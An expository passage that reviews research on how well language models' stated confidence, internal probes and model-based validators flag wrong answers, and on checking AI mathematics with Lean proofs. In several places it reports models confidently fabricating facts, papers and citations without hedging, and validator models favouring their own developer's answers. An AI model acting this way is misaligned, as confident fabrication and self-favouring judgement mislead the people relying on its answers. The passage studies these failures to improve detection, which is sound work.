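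A larger study supports the general finding, though its numbers are less striking. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and requested a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Size explains only part of this range. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.565 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.771, although they are nearly the same size. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.793, well above GPT-5.4 at 0.649. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) likewise found, on 200 private questions, that stated confidence was generally better in larger models and with more reasoning, but not always in newer models. Two of the 15 models tested beat the human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

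AUROC also varies with the subject of the question. Averaged over Cacioli's models, it was 0.750 on applied and professional questions and 0.655 on formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose run was incomplete, scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science. For reasoning models in high-stakes fields, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.60 for confidence obtained by prompting. The high scores on TriviaQA may therefore be unusual.

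Cacioli also had to withdraw one of his own findings. His program had entered a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find one in a response, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 responses from gpt-oss-120b. Excluding those values raised the model's AUROC from 0.530 to 0.800.

### Training a model to report uncertainty

Small models can learn to give more informative confidence estimates. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state the probability that its answer is wrong. They sampled several answers to each trivia question and measured their spread with a relative of semantic entropy. They used answers labelled right or wrong to convert this spread into a probability of error, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for stating a number close to that probability. The answers stayed fixed, so the model couldn't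 increase its reward by changing them.

For comparison, Jenane and colleagues trained another version directly on whether each answer was wrong. If *u* is the stated probability of error and *z* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the reward is 1 − (*u* − *z*)². The average reward is highest when the model states the real chance of error. If that chance is 30%, stating 0.3 loses 0.21 on average, while stating 0 loses 0.30. They tested every version on trivia and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that they had not used in training.

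| Version | Trivia calibration error | Trivia AUROC | Mathematics calibration error | Mathematics AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Original model, reasoning about its uncertainty first | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Trained on right and wrong answers | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Trained on the spread of answers | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Both kinds of training greatly improved the ranking of trivia answers. On mathematics, the model trained on right and wrong answers was as badly calibrated as the original. The model trained on spread was very well calibrated, but when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the wrong one still had higher confidence about a third of the time.

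A model trained on the spread of its answers learns a version of the consistency check that takes less compute, so it also states a low chance of error for wrong answers that it repeats every time. The experiment covers one model, and the training may not work on others. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a planned attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its own consistency failed, and that only a variant devised afterwards worked.

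### Rewording the request

Meyer and colleagues kept each question and answer fixed and reworded the request for a confidence score. One version asked for the probability that the answer was correct on a scale from 0 to 100. Another asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. Scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4–9% of answers crossed the 80% threshold. Someone who checks only answers below 80% would therefore check a somewhat different set after a harmless change of wording.

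Xia and colleagues found much smaller changes, but they varied the wording of the instruction to answer, for instance from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Stated confidence in equivalent answers then had a standard deviation of only 1 or 2 points. A steady score is not necessarily informative, since a model that always states 99% is perfectly steady. Between answers with different meanings, stated confidence changed by only 3 to 7 points more than between equivalent answers, compared with 17 to 25 points more for token probability and P(True). If a model names Florence in one attempt and Siena in another, its stated confidence may be nearly the same for both, even though at least one answer is wrong.

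Changing the form of the request can have a larger effect. Cacioli compared the confidence percentages stated by 20 models with their results on an earlier test in which they had to keep or withdraw each answer. Models that did well in one format were no more likely to do well in the other (rank correlation 0.00), although the two tests also used different questions. The timing of the request matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics, mentioned earlier, predicted whether its answer was correct no better than chance before it solved a problem, but was informative afterwards.

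Combining results from several wordings of a question can also make a confidence score more accurate. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) had models compare complete statements, such as that Balach Marri died in Afghanistan or that he died in Iran, and used the statements' probabilities to calculate confidence in the preferred one. With a single wording, most models were overconfident. Averaging over five wordings, and counting a wording as zero if it favoured a different answer, reduced Gemma 3 4B's calibration error from 0.27 to 0.05. The facts in this test are common enough to appear well beyond Wikipedia, and every list of options includes the right answer, so the method has not been tested on questions with no right option.

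### Deciding which answers to check

A stated confidence number is useful to someone who can check only some answers if wrong answers get lower numbers than right ones. Good calibration alone does not ensure this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar calibration errors for stated confidence (0.036) and agreement between samples (0.043), but agreement had more than twice the resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal.

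The evidence supports asking a large recent model for its confidence after it has answered, then checking the answers with the lowest scores first. This method is worth testing on a hundred or so similar questions with known answers, because how well it works depends on the model, the subject and the wording. If nearly every score is 95% or higher, or if the wrong answers score as high as the right ones, the scores should not be used to decide what to check.

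Even a signal that passes this trial can mislead on harder questions, for the same reason as the earlier check. That check passed 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a model gives high confidence at the same rates and 90% of its trivia answers are right, 97% of its high-confidence trivia answers are right. If only 10% of its answers about obscure facts are right, only 31% of its high-confidence answers about them are right. A score-to-probability conversion fitted on trivia would still give those answers a 97% chance of being right.

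The signal may also weaken even if trivia scores improve. Cacioli found that Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence, which accounts for most of the newer model's higher AUROC. On the questions that only the newer model got wrong, its stated confidence still averaged 91%. An improvement of this kind gives no reason to expect lower confidence on facts the model has never seen. The change from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 is more encouraging, because average confidence on the remaining errors fell from 89% to 81%.

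In tests where needed information is missing, models' wording gives little sign of the gap. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared complete questions with versions missing what they referred to. Five open models asked for clarification in about a third of the incomplete cases and guessed in the rest. Their accuracy fell, but they expressed no more uncertainty than on the complete questions. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models to write code, with prompts that included nonexistent software. Even the three models that fabricated least hedged only 29% of their fabrications.

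When a fact has no reference at all, stated confidence also has a limit that no training can remove. Mason and Anand give the example of a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. They argue that a model which sees only the question must respond the same way whether or not the study exists. This is true if no training text mentions the study or anything that bears on it, because the model, and so its stated confidence, is then the same in both cases. The claim is too strong for a well-known study, whose existence would have changed the training corpus and therefore the model. Where the limit does apply, a well-trained model could state low confidence in both cases, which would correctly indicate that the answer is a guess but could not show whether the guess was right.

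## Signals inside the model

A model's stated confidence is part of the text it generates, but the numbers the network computes before writing that text can contain information the wording leaves out. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has about 30 layers, and each hidden state contains about 4,000 numbers. Reading this internal activity requires access to the network, so developers can study any of their own models, while outside researchers mostly use open ones.

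### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state, in this case whether an answer is wrong. Training one takes four steps:

1. Put many questions to the model and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Run the model over each question and answer, and record the hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the hidden states and labels.
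4. Test the classifier on questions that played no part in its training.

The classifier computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b gives a total, which σ converts into a number between 0 and 1. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and b = −0.1, the total would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, and p would be about 0.73. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only w and b, so that p is high for wrong answers and low for right ones.

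The last step is essential because a probe with 4,000 weights can fit a few hundred training answers perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The token a probe reads determines what it can detect. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes between reading the hidden state before and after the model writes its answer. A probe that reads it before can only predict whether the model is likely to get the question right, while one that reads it after can also respond to the particular answer. The best layer to read also varies by model. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found that it was between 13 and 18 of 32 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and between 19 and 25 of 28 in a Qwen model.

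Aiersilan's probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on held-out parts of four datasets, while methods based on repeated sampling never exceeded 0.541. The comparison may be unfair to sampling, which measures how much a model's own answers vary, because two of the datasets, HaluEval and FEVER, supply ready-made true and false text.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined what such probes detect. They computed the difference between the average hidden states of factual and hallucinated examples and used it as a direction. An example's position along that direction predicted whether it was factual or hallucinated with an AUROC of 0.834. A linear probe that used the full hidden state, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.952 and matched or beat 12 more elaborate designs.

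When Lee and colleagues removed the direction from the hidden states, detection fell to chance. Removing the direction gives the two groups the same average and leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to use, so this drop is less informative than it sounds. They also tested ready-made pairs instead of answers the models had written, and they limit their conclusions to that setting.

### Recognising a name

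Models also represent whether they recognise the subject of a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details about it right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong. They searched the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Ideally, each direction, or feature, is active on one recognisable kind of text.

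Ferrando and colleagues found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. "12 Angry Men" activated the first, while "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan" activated the second. This pattern held for all four kinds of subject. They also tested the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. As expected, the unknown-name feature was active more often on these titles and the known-name feature less often.

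In another experiment, researchers asked a model whether it was sure it knew each name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although the features differed between known and unknown names. This is further evidence that a model's internal activity can contain information missing from its stated confidence.

### A circuit that declines by default

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this kind of recognition. When it had only to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the first word of a reply and pieced together the following process:

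1. The chat format itself activates "can't answer" features, so the model starts out inclined to decline.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that inclination.
3. If the name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress both of the other groups.
4. Once the "can't answer" features are weak enough, features for the subject matter determine the reply. For Michael Jordan, the reply is "Basketball".

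The process can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan.

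The model confidently fabricates an answer because recognising the name suppresses its tendency to decline, even though the user asked about something more specific. It then completes the sentence as plausibly as it can, and nothing in this part of the process adds a hedge. A famous paper in Karpathy's field is a very plausible completion. The "known answer" features were less active for the question about Karpathy than for the one about Jordan, but a reader can't see that difference in the reply.

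The same explanation fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models abstain more often on made-up works than on real but little-known ones. It also suggests that models are more likely to fabricate an answer when asked about a famous person's childhood pet than about an unknown person's.

### What the interventions show

A feature that is active whenever a model declines might cause the declining or only accompany it. Both groups of researchers tested this by changing the strength of features while the model ran.

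| Model and question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown names | Strengthen the unknown-name feature | It declines almost every time |
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown names | Strengthen the known-name feature | It declines slightly less often |
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown names | Stop the network from using the unknown-name direction | It declines much less often |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" features | It names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
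| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Michael Jordan | Weaken "known answer" features | It sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Michael Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" features | It still doesn't decline |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" features | It eventually declines |

These experiments show that the features can change whether a model answers. They are weaker evidence of how much the features matter in normal use, because the changes were very large. Ferrando and colleagues added a feature at about twice the size of the whole hidden state, and the Anthropic researchers also needed strengths far above normal. Ferrando and colleagues also tested ten random features in the same way, which helps rule out that any large disturbance makes a model decline. Blocking the unknown-name direction is better evidence of its normal role, since it adds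 nothing artificial. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Anthropic researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether the model will be wrong when it does answer. The best one in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements that something is unknown, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to represent things being unknown. But its link with errors is only a correlation. Probes in general have the same limit, because a successful probe shows that the information can be read from the hidden state, but not whether the model uses it.

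A model can also recognize an entity and still be wrong about it. An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Changing the recognition features affected this false answer too, so the features seem to control access to whatever the model has stored, including its mistakes.

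### Flagging invented details as the model writes

A probe can check every token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained one to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*). They asked several open models for detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and published references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not. Adding short trivia answers brought the training set to about 25,000 samples.

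The probe gives each token a probability, and the highest one within a name or date becomes that item's score. This suits phrases such as "born in 2002", in which only the last digits may be wrong. A second version also trains small additions to the network's layers, called adapters, which improve detection but can alter what the model writes. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
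|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Obeso and colleagues used an adapted version of semantic entropy for long answers. The linear probe's advantage was less consistent in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe scored 0.845 on mathematics and semantic entropy scored 0.852.

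An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. When its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of supported items, the better probe found 72% of the invented ones in long factual answers. If 100 of 1,000 names and dates are invented, it will flag 72 of these and 90 of the supported ones, so more than half of its warnings will be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to make Llama 3.3 70B stop and abstain on SimpleQA. Accuracy rose on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers judge the method impractical for everyday use.

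The labels are also imperfect. A human checker agreed with them on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 729 of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as errors.

A more serious problem for undocumented facts is that Obeso and colleagues counted an item as hallucinated if the search found too little information to judge it. A true detail that appears nowhere online therefore gets the same label as an invented one. The probe's score for such a detail is weak evidence of whether it is true, though the labeling is reasonable if the purpose is to flag whatever a reader cannot verify.

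The probes also worked on text written by other models, with AUROCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In that case, a probe reads its own model's internal response to the text, not the internal activity of the model that wrote it. Probes did worse on text from larger models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the information needed to check it. A second model does not help if the fact was missing from both models' training data.

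### Certain and wrong, with the right answer in store

Recognition features and missing knowledge cannot explain errors about facts a model has learned. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by whether the model holds the right answer and how much certainty it assigns to the wrong one.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
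| The model lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

One study tested which facts a model had stored by giving it three worked examples and collecting six answers to each question. A fact counted as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 66% of the facts tested on TriviaQA counted as known and about 30% as unknown, leaving few in between.

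They then asked the known questions again with different instructions, and the models got 3–14% of them wrong. Some instructions were meant to invite errors, for instance by describing a student who only needs to pass a test, but ordinary ones had nearly the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when an instruction asked for truthful and accurate responses.

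Simhi and colleagues checked their classification by changing the models' hidden states during answering. They subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, then added a multiple of the difference while the model answered. This can only bring out an answer the model already holds. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors about known facts and 5–7% of those about unknown facts. The higher rate for known facts supports the classification, though most errors of both kinds remained. Some of the corrections for unknown facts may be lucky guesses, or may involve facts that the models held but failed to produce in six attempts.

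When models got facts they knew wrong under a new instruction, between 9% and 43% of the errors had high certainty, so they looked as reliable as the models' typical right answers. The share depended on the model, the questions and whether certainty was measured by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, or semantic entropy. Chat training made this worse. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while in the chat version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

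High-certainty errors also recurred more often than other errors when the instructions changed. For Llama on Natural Questions, the sets of errors with a high token probability under two different instructions overlapped by 26% on average, compared with 5% for equally large random samples of errors. The high-certainty errors are therefore unlikely to be mere noise from an imperfect threshold.

Methods that measure certainty did well on hallucinations overall but much worse on high-certainty errors. A linear probe did almost as well on these errors as on other hallucinations, and training it on more examples of them raised its score further. This is the best argument for looking inside a model when its answers already seem consistent. But it applies only to facts the model has learned, and an answer without any reference belongs in the bottom row of the table.

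### What else a probe might be reading

A probe learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training set, which could be truth but could also be the topic, the fame of the subject or the style of the text. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this in RAGTruth, a dataset of three tasks in which models work from supplied text. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning data into prose, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising.

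Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that marks every data-to-prose response as a hallucination and every other response as sound. It had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for an established probe and 0.73 to 0.75 for two versions of the leading detector. Within individual tasks, the token-level version of that detector scored only 0.40 to 0.64. A probe could identify the data-to-prose task perfectly from the hidden state, so a detector could score well on the mixed set of tasks by recognising the task.

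Linear probes trained on RAGTruth scored about 0.51 on questions from SQuAD. These experiments mostly concern responses that conflict with a supplied text, so they don't directly show how well probes work on facts the model recalls from memory. Dubanowska and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a probe's accuracy at detecting true statements fell to chance when the test sentences were negated.

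Other studies report the same difficulty. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several datasets and found that most probes failed on the other datasets, though some worked across similar tasks. Lee and colleagues found that the direction separating factual from hallucinated examples in one dataset was nearly unrelated to the direction in another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that probes carry over between similar skills, such as two kinds of factual retrieval, but not between very different ones.

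By contrast, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe showed no drop in performance on unseen medical questions and scored 0.86 on mathematics, although its training labels concerned only factual details. On trivia, a version trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of one trained on trivia. Transfer in the other direction was worse, with a gap of about 0.10 on long answers. Simhi and colleagues' probe lost less than 5% when trained under one kind of instruction and tested under another, but the questions came from the same dataset. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred among five types of truth but did poorly on flattering lies and on statements made after an instruction to act as a dishonest person.

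The results on whether probes transfer to new tasks conflict less than they seem to. Probes mostly transfer when the training data is varied or the new task resembles the old one, and tend to fail when a narrow dataset lets them rely on an easier cue. All these results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they do not measure how well probes would work in the leading commercial models of 2026.

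Even a probe that transfers well may detect recall instead of truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination: those with no basis in what the model has learned, and those driven by a misleading association. In the second kind, such as inferring the host of the 1984 Olympics from an actress's nationality, the model's internal process resembles recall of a true fact. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something. A probe could still be useful for facts without a reference, because pure invention should produce different hidden states from recall. It would be weakest on questions like the one about Karpathy, where the model has learned a good deal about the subject and the answer fits that subject well.

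Fame is a particular problem because a probe that detects only whether a subject is famous, like the hypothetical detector described earlier, can still score well on a mixed test. A tester can remove this cue by comparing answers about the same person. For example, the tester could ask for the birth year and first pet's name of a hundred well-known people who have never made the pet's name public, so that any specific name is a fabrication. The set should also include people whose first pet's name is on record, since the probe might simply be reacting to questions about pets.

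## Checking answers to questions that nobody has solved

Nobody knows the correct answer to an open question, so testers can't label answers as right or wrong to train or test a probe. They can still have other models look for faults in an answer, require a proof that a computer can check, wait for events to settle the question, or check whether the answer contradicts the model's answers to related questions.

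### Five hundred unanswered questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models look for faults in answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They selected the questions from unanswered posts on 80 of its sites.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Unanswered posts | About 3 million |
| After rules on age, views and votes | 33,916 |
| After screening by language models | 7,685 |
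| After human review | 500 |

The rules kept posts that were at least two years old, had plenty of views and votes, and had no answers. In the screening, GPT-4o attempted each question, and the reasoning model o4-mini judged whether the question was clear, objective and solvable in principle. The screening removed a question as too easy if o4-mini estimated more than a 40% chance that GPT-4o's answer was right, or more than a 70% chance that experts could solve it. Of the final 500 questions, 395 are in the science category, which includes mathematics. In some of the others, the poster wants the title of a science-fiction book they only partly remember.

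A question listed as unsolved may already have a published answer. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed. Nie and colleagues accept that some of their questions may be unsolved only because few people have tried. A correct answer to one of those could come from an existing reference.

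### How the validators work

A validator is a procedure that tries to rule out wrong answers without having the correct one. Nie and colleagues built theirs from requests to language models. Their main version has three stages:

1. Cycle consistency: the model infers from the answer what the question must have been, then compares this with the real question.
2. Fact and logic check: the model looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
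3. Correctness: the model judges whether the answer is accurate and complete.

Each of the three stages collects three verdicts, and the answer moves on only if all three are positive. An answer therefore needs nine positive verdicts to pass.

Measuring a validator's errors requires questions with known answers, so Nie and colleagues used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. They collected 500 answers from five models and hid the correct answers from the validators. The next table shows each validator's precision, the share of the answers it passed that were right, and its recall, the share of the right answers that it passed. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

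| Validator | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple request | 13% | 91% | 89% |
| o3, simple request | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| o3, three stages | 31% | 34% | 11% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must pass the answer | 40% | 25% | 6% |

The figures for the last validator imply that 65 of the 500 answers (13%) were right. The validator passed 40 answers, of which 16 (40%) were right, and rejected the other 49 right answers. A pass can therefore help an expert decide what to read first, but it is far from confirmation. The validator's overall accuracy was 85%, slightly below the 87% it would have reached by rejecting every answer.

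Repeating the judgement helps less than it would if the verdicts were independent. If o3 wrongly passed 45% of bad answers each time, fewer than one bad answer in a thousand would pass all nine independent verdicts. The actual rate was 11%, probably because a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again. A longer version with five rounds had lower precision and recall than the three-stage one.

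The models also overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. The three-stage pipeline with o3 largely removed this bias. Weaker validators could not even rank the models reliably, since four different models came first across the six validators tested.

### Is checking easier than answering?

Nie and colleagues built validators because they expected models to be better at checking hard answers than at producing them. On the exam, o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. As models got stronger, their accuracy rose faster at judging than at answering. The pattern was similar on 30 Stack Exchange questions, but that is a small sample, and people had already answered those questions.

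The 20% and the 65% are not directly comparable, because a judge that guesses "right" or "wrong" is correct half the time, while a random answer to an open-ended exam question is almost never correct. Most of the answers were also wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would probably have beaten 65%. The table gives better evidence that o3 can check answers it might not have found, because even with a simple request it passed 78% of right answers and only 45% of wrong ones.

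### What happened on the unsolved questions

OpenAI's o3-pro did best on the 500 unsolved questions, with 75 answers (15%) passing the three-stage validator. None of the older GPT-4o's answers passed. Across all models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. Experts and the people who posted the questions checked answers to 91 of these and confirmed 10: six in mathematics and one each in physics, statistics, programming and the history of computing.

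Of the questions checked, 11% had a correct answer. With the 53 unchecked questions included, the share would be between 7%, if none of them had a correct answer, and 44%, if all of them did. Nie and colleagues warn that the checked answers are more likely to be wrong than the rest, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. A common fault was citing a work that does not exist, which the validator missed because its models did not search the web.

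Precision also falls when fewer of the answers are right. At the rates in the table, o3's pipeline has a precision of 31% when 13% of answers are right, but only 11% when 4% are right. The rates are probably also different on unsolved questions. A validator that passed 11% of wrong answers would have passed about 55 of GPT-4o's 500 answers even if all of them were wrong, but it passed none. Results on the exam are therefore only a rough guide to how the validator performs on unsolved questions.

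In June 2026 the project's website, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, listed nine systems and ten solved questions. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, with 88 answers (17.6%) passing, but no confirmed solutions. The number of solved questions had not changed since September 2025, so GPT-5's lack of confirmed solutions may reflect a shortage of reviewers more than the quality of its answers. Validators can process new answers within minutes, but the project depends on volunteers to confirm them.

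### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules.

A simple example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, their sum is 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number. In Lean, the proof must use the definition of "even", name *m* + *n* as the number to be doubled, and justify the last equality by the rule for multiplying out brackets. If the proof named *m* − *n* instead, the two sides would not match and Lean's kernel would reject it. The kernel checks only whether each step follows, so it needs no reference solution, and the model's tone and stated confidence don't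 affect the result.

Lean's kernel cannot check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone formalises the question of whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to exclude 2. Since 2 is even and is not the sum of two primes, a model could disprove the formal statement in a few lines. Lean would rightly accept the disproof, but the original question would still be open.

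Part of Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several precise meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. All three are legitimate formal statements, so a mathematician has to decide which one Erdős meant.

Adamczewski and Bloom's test consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. Fifty of the formal statements came from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. An automated system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that each matched the original problem.

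A program called Comparator then checks the submission. It accepts a proof only if the proof establishes exactly the trusted statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes when the kernel rechecks everything from the beginning. Comparator therefore rejects a proof that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial, or that leaves a gap marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The result still depends on the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment they run in.

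Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the others resolved none. Astra resolved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. It disproved one of these, a 1931 conjecture about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums.

A model that scores zero may still have found a valid argument but failed to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relied on standard results that Lean's mathematical library lacks. The test therefore gives almost perfect evidence that the proofs it accepts are correct, but much weaker evidence that the attempts it rejects are wrong.

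Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a large release from OpenAI. No model Epoch AI had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026. The models' training data therefore predated every known solution, though it may have contained most of the ideas a solution needed.

### Seven hundred manuscripts, partly verified

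On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. Some had Lean proofs, while others had only ordinary written proofs. About 42% of the main results had a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

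OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in two others. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts and said it had found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error. A complete Lean proof could not have contained that error, because the steps after it would no longer have followed. Since one mistake undermined three manuscripts, counting related papers separately exaggerates the evidence.

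The withdrawals do not give an error rate for the unverified results, because nobody had checked them all. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest, only one of which was verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

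OpenAI had been more selective in August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten results had Lean proofs with no "sorry" gaps. That is a weaker guarantee than Comparator gives, because a proof without such gaps could still assume its conclusion as an axiom.

A mathematician who cannot wait for human reviewers might ask another model to check a result. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that GPT-5.6 Sol described at least one of the high-profile October results as "a serious hallucination". Here the model acted as an informal validator. Its response is a reason to examine the result, but weak evidence that the result is false, because Nie and colleagues' most precise validator rejected three-quarters of the right answers.

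Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new or important. Experts have to judge that by reading the work, and several found the October manuscripts hard to follow.

### When a formal proof is not available

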